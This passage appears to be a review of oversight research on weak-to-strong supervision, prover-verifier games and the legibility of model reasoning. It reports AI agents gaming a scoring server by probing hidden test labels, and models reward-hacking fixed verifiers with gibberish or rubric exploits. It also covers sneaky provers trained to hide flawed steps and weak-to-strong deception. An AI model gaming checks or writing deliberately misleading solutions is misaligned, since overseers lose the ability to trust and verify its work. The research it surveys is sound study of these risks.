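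Rahman and colleagues then tried to fix Llama-3.2-3B before starting reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on a further 52 billion tokens of maths text, then fine-tuned both this copy and the original model on 43,500 maths problems, with either full worked reasoning or final solutions only. Reinforcement learning on eight problems, or with majority voting as the reward, produced substantial gains only after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and the extra maths text made those gains larger. When 70% of the rewards were corrupted, the model without the extra maths text did not improve, even after fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

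These results fit the idea that faithful reasoning helps a model learn from weak rewards, but they don't isolate its effect. Training on worked reasoning also teaches a model to write long solutions and exposes it to far more text per problem. The worked examples also all had verified correct answers. The student could learn from weak supervision because it had first received good supervision on the same subject, and good supervision may not be possible for tasks beyond human ability.

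### When the data change

Most weak-to-strong experiments test the student on the kind of data it was trained on. But a reward model may have to judge conversations unlike those its teacher labeled. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. The teacher learned from the original preference labels in one half of a dataset, then labeled the other half for the student.

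Success on the original dataset did not reliably carry over. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, beat its teacher by 1.7 percentage points on new UltraFeedback examples and by 5.8 on another dataset, HelpSteer3, but by only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 3.1 points below its teacher even on HelpSteer3.

The weak labels caused only a small part of this loss. Students trained in the ordinary way scored on average 1.0 point below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on the others. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of those 6.4 points to weak supervision. The other 5.2 or so would have been lost even if the student had learned from correct labels on the original dataset. The datasets differ in their prompts, writing styles and annotators' instructions, and the researchers could not separate the effects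 of these differences.

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset overwrites general features from pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_weak + λ · (average squared difference between the two models' hidden states)

L_weak is the usual loss on the teacher's labels. Hidden states are the numbers a model computes internally at each token, and ANCHOR compares those from the last layer over the response tokens. Unlike a KL penalty, which restrains the student's output probabilities, ANCHOR's penalty restrains the hidden states used to compute them.

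With ANCHOR, the Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 4.4 points on Anthropic's data, compared with 0.6 without it. Across all settings, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. It did not always help. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 recovered on that dataset but ended 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data. Simpler ways of limiting fine-tuning, such as stopping early, gave part of the benefit in the one setting where Le and colleagues compared them.

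### Which labels to trust

Another way to improve weak supervision is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with a trust function, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a teacher's answer is correct. Its input is the teacher's hidden state at the last token of the answer. Earlier research suggested that a model's internal states can indicate whether an answer is right, even when the model gives a wrong answer confidently.

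The trust function needs labeled examples to learn from. For multiple-choice questions, it learned to predict which of the teacher's answers were right on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. It then scored the teacher's answers on five other datasets without using those datasets' labels. The student trained only on the highest-scoring answers, about 98% of which were correct. For maths, the trust function learned from one set of problems and selected training solutions from a harder set. The researchers then tested the student on AIME, an American competition. For chess, the labeled and unlabeled puzzles came from the same collection.

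The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent, that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report. The last three columns compare students trained on equal numbers of examples.

| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
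| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME maths | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtering helped in every row, but the gains varied widely. It helped most for OLMo2 on multiple-choice questions, where unfiltered labels had barely improved the student. With Qwen3 on AIME, unfiltered labels already worked nearly as well as correct ones.

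In one chess pairing, the student trained on trusted labels beat the student trained on correct labels. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the dataset's answers, the student scored 43.6%. That was almost the same as with the teacher's moves, and well above the 39.9% from training on correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but a random selection of equally easy ones gave the 14-billion-parameter student only 35.9%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain.

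Trusted labels also made bootstrapping more effective. When each newly trained chess student taught the next larger one, the final Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

The method has two requirements that limit its use for human oversight. It needs correct answers to similar questions in the same format, because the trust function became unreliable when the researchers changed formats, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs the teacher's hidden states, which a human teacher doesn't have in any usable form.

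### Which teacher suits the student

A trust function ranks labels by how likely they are to be correct. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that it can be a mistake to choose among several teachers in the same way, by picking the most accurate one, because a student inherits only some of its teacher's errors.

A less accurate teacher can produce a more accurate student. Suppose two correct proofs each deserve a score of 1, but the student can't tell them apart, so it gives both the same score. Teacher A scores them 1.0 and 0.4, and teacher B scores both 0.65. Teacher B is more accurate, with an average squared error of about 0.12 against A's 0.18. But a student trained on A's scores learns their average, 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09, while a student trained on B's scores learns 0.65 and has the same error as B, about 0.12.

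Li and Cai work out the general rule for students that are linear in the labels, such as a linear final layer on fixed features. In the simplest case, a teacher's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot:

teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + the error it would have with correct labels

Of teacher A's error of 0.18, the student inherits 0.09 and filters out the other 0.09, but it inherits all of teacher B's error. The same filtering produces the misfit bound, and here it bears on the choice of teacher.

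The teachers' labels don't show which part is which. If both proofs in the example were wrong and deserved 0, A's and B's scores would be unchanged, but B's student would now be the better one, because 0.65 is closer to 0 than 0.7 is. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabeled data can settle such cases in general.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose how to weight the teachers. With m teachers and n correct labels, the student's expected squared error is at most v·d/n above that of the best mixture of teachers, where d is at most m − 1 and v is an upper bound on the average squared label. For scores between 0 and 1, v is at most 1, so with three teachers and 100 correct labels the gap is at most 0.02. The number of labels needed depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student. The bound assumes enough unlabeled data to know exactly how the candidate students'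 predictions relate to one another.

It is still unknown whether accuracy is often a misleading measure of a teacher's value in practice. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and their theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes the student's features. In one constructed set of teachers, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly, and 0.34 when they had more structure.

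### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Even if a weak model's answers are poor, comparing them with those of a still weaker model may show which way improvement lies. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, turn this comparison into a training signal. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and learns to match a teacher's probabilities at each token. Yu and colleagues replace the teacher with a combination of three frozen models:

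teacher's probabilities = softmax(z_base + α · (z⁺ − z⁻))

The z's are logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. z_base comes from a copy of the student made before training, z⁺ from the better of two small models and z⁻ from the worse one. The number α sets how much weight the difference between the small models gets.

Suppose the student gives equal probability to a right and a wrong next step in a proof. The better small model gives the right step a probability of 28%, and the worse one gives it 5%. Both favour the wrong step, so imitating either would make the student worse. But the odds of the right step are about 7.4 times higher under the better model than under the worse one. With α = 1, multiplying the student's even odds by 7.4 gives the right step a probability of 88%. The method would mislead the student if the better small model had instead given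 the wrong step a higher probability than the worse one did.

The cleanest test used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B to train Qwen3-8B, with no extra training for the small models. On four sets of competition maths problems, the small models averaged 14.9% and 1.7% respectively, while Qwen3-8B rose from 17.0% to 23.0% after training. It gained 11.1 points on one set but 1.4 on another, and its coding scores improved by only 1.2 points on average.

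Yu and colleagues report a much larger gain when the better small model was a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning. The student then scored 51.8% on maths, compared with 46.5% when it imitated that model directly. But the small model itself scored 48.8%, far above the student's original 17.0%, so it was the stronger model on this task despite its size. A third version, which compared one small model's predictions after a correct hint and after a wrong one, raised the maths score by 1.4 points and needed a correct solution for each training problem.

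*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method, developed at the same time, that also transfers only the change that reinforcement learning made to a small model. Both methods are meant to avoid the limit on performance that comes with imitating a weak teacher's final answers.

### An automated search for better methods

AI agents have also developed weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to learn from weak labels. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

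Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best result was 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, loosely worded research direction. They shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that agents without assigned directions soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

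The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It exploits the fact that swapping the two responses should reverse the student's answer. The steps are:

1. Search the student's hidden states, without labels, for a signal that reverses when the responses are swapped.
2. Compare this signal with the weak labels, and train the student mainly on examples where the two agree.
3. Make small random changes to the student's parameters, and move towards those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent under swapping.
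4. Repeat the process 16 times and combine the predictions, leaving out extreme values.

Another method, which scored 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence about the correct label that may be wrong. Suppose the untrained student assigns an 80% probability to response A being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 73%, so A is still the more likely answer. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability drops to 31%. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from features of each example, trains the student on the corrected labels, and then uses the trained student to correct the labels again.

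Both methods draw much of their information from the strong model itself. A third method does too. It keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit how the strong model groups similar examples, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. A simpler method, which trained first on the teacher's most confident labels and then on all of them, reached 0.68.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

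Unlimited submissions still affect how to interpret the agents' result of 0.97. Even an honest agent could keep whichever idea scored best on the test data, which made that data part of the search, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with the human result of 0.23 is also uneven, because that result came from a narrower search over existing methods.

Tests on other tasks provide better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding, allowing only their settings to change. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the human-tuned result was about half as high. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's unassisted answers, which were much poorer for code. Self-generated rewards failed similarly in Rahman and colleagues'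 experiments when the model's knowledge of the subject was weak.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, by asking for a single-token choice between A and B. Anthropic's shorter account calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The test therefore doesn't show whether the best method would work on a commercial model.

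### What a high PGR shows

A high PGR doesn't show how much the teacher contributed, as the chess results of Burns and colleagues suggested. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the student, Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning, while its teacher scored 52.6% and the ceiling model scored 87.0%. The student would therefore have a PGR of 0.78 without learning anything from the teacher.

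PGR is also unstable when the teacher scores close to the ceiling. In one of Le and colleagues' experiments with harmlessness data, a student with a PGR of over 1,500% scored little more than one point above its teacher. On another harmlessness dataset, the student scored below the teacher.

The most persuasive result would be a high PGR on new data, with a method fixed in advance and a large improvement over the untrained student. The agents' best method came fairly close to this when it was applied to maths, though the researchers could still adjust its settings. The coding result and the inconclusive trial on Sonnet 4 are reasons not to expect similar success elsewhere.

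### Where the teacher cannot see

An average can also hide where a student's errors are. If the teacher can judge 80% of the cases in a test, a student that is right on 95% of those cases and 50% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 86%. A student that is right on 86% of each group has the same overall accuracy and therefore the same PGR, but the first student would look better to the teacher.

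A student might therefore look aligned on cases within the teacher's knowledge and behave differently on other cases. Early experiments gave students goals that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted the errors they made on cases they were able to get right but that lay outside the teacher's knowledge. Students made more of these errors as the gap between the models widened, a pattern researchers have called weak-to-strong deception. The counts don't establish that a student intended to deceive, since a conflict between goals could produce the same errors.

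Le and colleagues' tests on new datasets address a related problem, but they measure changes in the data, not what the teacher knows. To find out how a student behaves beyond its teacher's knowledge, researchers need correct answers to questions the teacher gets wrong. People supervising a model more capable than themselves might get such answers by spending much more time on a small sample of cases or by having the model make its work easier to check.

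## Writing solutions a weaker model can check

A model trained only to get correct answers can become harder to check as it improves. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a large model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower. They also made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

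Their remedy was the prover-verifier game, which trains the large model (the prover) against a small one that judges its solutions (the verifier).

### What makes a solution checkable

Checkability is a property of the two models together. Kirchner and colleagues require two things of the pair:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write, even one trained to mislead it.

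A verifier must accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. Either is easy alone, since a verifier can accept everything or reject everything, but no language model does both perfectly. The researchers therefore measure how often the prover is right, how well the verifier recognises its correct solutions, and how much training another prover needs before the verifier accepts its incorrect solutions. They count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is faulty.

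*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original game for yes/no questions. The prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier earns its reward by answering correctly. In one toy task, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. It could see only part of the image, and the prover sent it a message about where to look.

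The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn whatever the prover's messages reveal and use that to answer "no" when "no" is right, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, for example to answering "yes" only when it sees a blue plus at the location the prover sends, the prover does best by sending the true location whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the equilibria of the game are exactly the complete and sound arrangements. At such an equilibrium, the prover gives its best reply and the verifier could not gain by committing to a different strategy.

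Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem for written solutions. It assumes a prover that could produce any solution, so for real models it describes a target but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### The game, round by round

The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school maths problems, then split the total in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. The prover is a single model with two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role it must solve the problem and explain each step. In the sneaky role it must slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Each round has four steps:

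1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. Train a fresh copy of the small model, the verifier, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
3. Train a fresh copy of the large model by reinforcement learning against this verifier, assigning one of the two roles at random each time.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the collection for the next round.

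Only the collection of solutions carries over, because both models restart from their original parameters.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. A solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, whether or not its answer is correct. A solution that scores above the average gets the difference between its score and the average if its answer suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), and the negative of that difference if it doesn't. The table shows the rewards for four solutions with made-up scores.

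| Score relative to the average | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.5 | correct | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| +0.5 | incorrect | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | correct | −1 | −1 |
| −2.5 | incorrect | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row earns less than the wrong one in the second. This departs from the theory, which requires any correct solution to earn more than any incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave the verifier's score if the answer suited the role and −2 otherwise, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the next verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. A very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training with this reward, but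 with the reward in the table it could no longer do so by the later rounds.

### What happens when the verifier stays fixed

The verifier doesn't change within a round, and the sneaky prover eventually finds wrong solutions that score as well as correct ones. OpenAI explains that retraining the verifier on those solutions stops the same trick from working again, so the prover has to find another. In a variant of the game, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They ran each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which generally took longer after each retraining.

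Later experiments show that a model can learn to fool a verifier that is not retrained. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fixed verifier with 1.5 billion parameters supplied the reward for training on maths problems, and GPT-4o separately judged samples of the answers. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's scores and GPT-4o's diverged sharply, and GPT-4o's fell steeply towards the end. The model had learned to output either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted both.

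Exploitation can also be much less obvious. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended medical and science questions. A fixed verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular risk. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that three frontier models unanimously judged the answer had not met. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker grader, though not necessarily less capable than the small model it graded. Its most common mistake was to give credit when an answer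 met only one part of a two-part criterion.

On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so the verifier's scores did not reveal the decline. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives more general cases in which the verifier's records are identical but true correctness changes in different ways. Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the work by other means.

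Training exploits only some of a verifier's errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against several flawed verifiers while an exact one scored every attempt. Training exploited the errors where a verifier gave too much credit for something the model could do. A fixed verifier can remain reliable if it has no such errors left. Anil and colleagues froze their verifiers after training and then optimised the prover against them. On the blue-plus task, every "yes" from the verifier trained in the game was still correct, whereas every "yes" from a verifier trained with a cooperative prover was wrong. But the verifier trained in the game only had to look at one patch of an image, and no comparably simple rule exists for judging a written proof.

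For harder mathematics, developers still retrain the verifier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) alternated between training a proof writer and training its verifier. Both were versions of the same model, so the verifier wasn't a weaker one. Each retraining needs labels for the new proofs, and people find these harder to supply as the errors become subtler. The verifier therefore examined each proof many times, and further checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. A proof with no confirmed fault was labeled correct. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. A much weaker verifier would probably miss more errors, and the procedure would then label those flawed proofs as correct.

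### Results on grade-school maths

In the main experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

The helpful and sneaky provers share one set of parameters, so the sneaky prover might have struggled only because training for the helpful role held it back. To rule this out, the researchers trained separate provers solely to attack the verifiers, using three rewards. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. Those with a hundredth resisted all three after the initial round, at least within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed.

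The method failed at both extremes of verifier size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust. This may be because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

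The flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions became subtler. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly, so the solution has each flatmate paying $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 rated small portions of such solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed low, as one would expect if one step was wrong and the rest were sound.

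### The test with human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors to test whether solutions written for a small verifier are also easier for people to check, and collected 15,983 judgements. The solutions came from the original model, two stages of the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each source, and had 45 seconds per solution without scratch paper or a calculator. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. They also excluded problems that a model always got right or always got wrong, about a third of the total in each round.

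The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they did about as well as on the original model's solutions, although the prover solved many more problems than that model. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder to judge, and the game prevented this.

This test included the helpful prover's honest mistakes but no sneaky solutions. The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. The participants judged these solutions fairly accurately, but less accurately in later rounds. Because they saw the rounds in order over about a month, fatigue could explain the decline, and practice could have hidden a larger decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

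If the decline is real, it points to a weakness in using the game to help people. The verifier learns from each new batch of misleading solutions, but the people who eventually read the solutions get no such training, so for them the game resembles optimisation against a fixed verifier. The main test supports the claim that people can tell the helpful prover's correct solutions from its mistakes, but it doesn't show that they can catch solutions written to deceive them, which soundness for people would require.

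The test also covers only short problems that most adults could solve with more time, so it can't show whether people would benefit in the same way when checking work they couldn't do themselves.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by requiring one model to be both correct and checkable a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which would mean the original model started at about 40%.

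Some of this loss may come from the experiment's design. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its parameters with a model learning to write wrong answers. The prover also had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. A mathematician who could write only textbook-ready lines while looking for a proof would probably find fewer proofs. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a readable solution.

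However, they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop, so it remains unclear how much better the game is than stopping earlier.

### A separate model to write the explanation

Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried the two-model approach in February 2026. They first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator, given the problem and the solver's solution, rewrites the solution for a small verifier. Like Kirchner and colleagues' prover, the translator has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, while the sneaky translator also sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

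They also change the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the translator's solution whenever it is correct, but the translator doesn't have to be correct every time. A system can then be checkable even if the translator gets some problems wrong, as long as the verifier rejects those solutions.

Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier commits first, a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the pair is complete and sound. In their proof, a translator that altered the solver's answer would get a higher reward by restoring it. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky translator would get a higher reward by writing that solution. They assume that a perfect verifier is available and that the translators can write anything, neither of which holds for real models.

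In the theoretical game, the faithful translator is rewarded for convincing the verifier even when the solver is wrong. In training, however, Kim and Lee reversed the sign of the reward in those cases, so the translator was penalized more for more convincing translations of wrong solutions. This requires knowing the correct answers.

The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 test problems, the original model scored 9.6%, the trained solver 57.0%, and the solver with its translator 56.9%. A single prover trained following Kirchner and colleagues' method scored 22.3%.

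The translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and the translator kept that answer 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy could hardly have differed from the solver's, so the close match between 57.0% and 56.9% is not very informative. The comparison with the single prover is also uncertain. The gap of nearly 35 points is much larger than the original tax of 20, and the reproduction used different models, prompts and training algorithms. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low score.

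Whether the translations are easier to check matters more. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee also observe that the translations grew shorter and more structured. They did not run a human study, so nobody has yet shown that this method preserves legibility for people.

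### Whether a translation reports how the model reached its answer

In this game, a translation counts as "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. The translator is also prompted to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

One of Kim and Lee's examples shows the consequences. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. Before training, the translator kept both steps. After eight rounds, it left out the addition and went straight from 126 to the answer, 168. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round also contains 42 and 126, but gives the answer as 126. The correct and incorrect solutions contain the same working, so a checker has to do the missing addition to tell them apart. This example shows that a shorter,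 tidier solution can be harder to check, but not how often this happens.

Expert referees found a similar fault in research-level maths when they graded 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten problems for *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Many solutions gave routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or papers that did not contain the claimed result.

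When a translation does include every step, it may not matter that the solver reasoned differently. If the solver finds the sum of the first n numbers with generating functions and the translator proves the formula by induction, the proof is valid however the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues accept such differences and distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which concerns how the model actually reasoned.

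The distinction matters more when no proof can settle the question. Suppose the solver recommends a diagnosis because of a misleading pattern in its training data. A translator could support the diagnosis with plausible medical reasons, and a doctor who read only the translation would not learn about the pattern. To find out why the solver chose the diagnosis, the doctor would need its original reasoning, and even that might be incomplete.

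Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look good to a verifier could encourage the model to hide its intentions. Using a separate translator avoids putting this pressure on the solver and leaves the solver's original reasoning available for inspection. But the translation exists only once the solver has finished, so it can't help a weaker model that must take over partway through. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) directly tests whether weaker models can take over in this way.

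## What it means for a weaker model to follow a stronger one

For a weaker model, following a stronger one can mean taking over its unfinished work, telling whether its finished work is right, or guessing what it will write next. Researchers have measured all three abilities, often under the name "legibility", but a weaker model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Checking, predicting and continuing

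A test of checking gives the weaker model a piece of work and asks whether it is correct, as in the prover-verifier game.

In a prediction test, the weaker model reads the stronger model's text one token at a time, and p is the probability it gave to each token before seeing it. The usual score is the cross-entropy, here the average of −ln(p). A token given 90% probability contributes 0.11 and one given 1% contributes 4.6, so a low score means the weaker model found the text predictable.

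A test of continuation stops the stronger model partway, lets the weaker model write on, and grades the result.

Text can be easy to predict and still be useless. Suppose a strong model begins its proof about the sum of the first n numbers with "We need to find the sum. Let us think step by step. First, let us recall what the question asks." A weak model could predict nearly every word and be no closer to a proof. Suppose instead that the strong model suggests writing the numbers in a row, then writing them again underneath in reverse order. A weak model that has never seen this trick would give the sentence a low probability, but the rest is easy to follow, because each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n+1).

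Checking a stronger model's work and continuing it are also separate abilities. Anyone who can multiply can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97, but few could take over halfway through an advanced method for finding the factors. Conversely, a strong model might state without proof that the sum of the first n numbers is a quadratic in n. A weaker model can work out the sum for n = 1, 2 and 3, fit a quadratic, and get the right formula without knowing whether the claim it relied on is true. If the strong model wrongly made the same claim about the sum of the first n squares, the weaker model would get a wrong formula just as easily.

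Jiao and colleagues also found a slight mismatch between prediction and continuation when they compared several differently trained versions of one model. The version that lost the least performance when a weaker model took over was not among those whose text the weaker model predicted best, though the differences in predictability were small.

### Handoff robustness

West and colleagues define a strong model's solution as intelligible to a weaker model if randomly handing control to the weaker model along the way does not make the solution fail. The weaker model only has to continue for a few steps without derailing it. They call this property handoff robustness and consider it a strong form of intelligibility because the weaker model helps build the solution instead of interpreting it afterwards.

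One attraction of the definition is that nobody has to write down in advance what clear reasoning looks like. That would be difficult, because a style that suits a mathematician may not suit a doctor or a small language model.

Jiao and colleagues turn the idea into a number:

handoff robustness = (team's score / strong model's solo score) × 100%

If a strong model solves 80% of problems alone and 72% when a weaker model takes over parts of the work, its handoff robustness is the ratio of the second score to the first, or 90%. A model that solves 50% alone and 49% with the same partner has a handoff robustness of 98%, although the team solves far fewer problems. Jiao and colleagues therefore read the ratio alongside the solo score.

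The number can also change with the choice of weaker model, the length of its turns, and whether the strong model ever gets control back. A solution that still works when the weaker model supplies single words might fail when it supplies whole steps.

### Where the definition goes wrong

A team can score well even if the weaker model uses nothing the stronger one wrote. For example, if the task is to add the numbers from 1 to 10 and the stronger model writes a page of generating functions, the weaker model could ignore the page, do the addition itself and write 55. The generating functions would then count as intelligible because the team got the right answer.

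To detect this, researchers need to know how well the weak model does alone. Suppose the strong model scores 80% alone and the team scores 76%, which gives a robustness of 95%. If the weak model scores 75% alone, it may have gained almost nothing from the strong model's work. If it scores 10% alone, the same 95% is good evidence that the strong model's work helped.

The definition can also count a weak model as following a strong one when the strong one has corrected its mistakes. If control passes back and forth, the weak model might write that 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 and the strong model might fix the error on its next turn, so they reach the right answer even though the weak model's contribution was wrong. This is acceptable if the strong model will always be present, but not for a doctor who has to take over a case permanently. A test for that situation should not let the strong model return.

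The strong model can also get a high score by giving the answer away. If it opens with "the answer is 5,050", its partner only has to copy the number. The partner learns nothing and has no way to check the answer. This is especially a problem when the grade depends only on the final answer, as in RLVR on maths problems. Stating a formula early would help much less if the task were to prove it.

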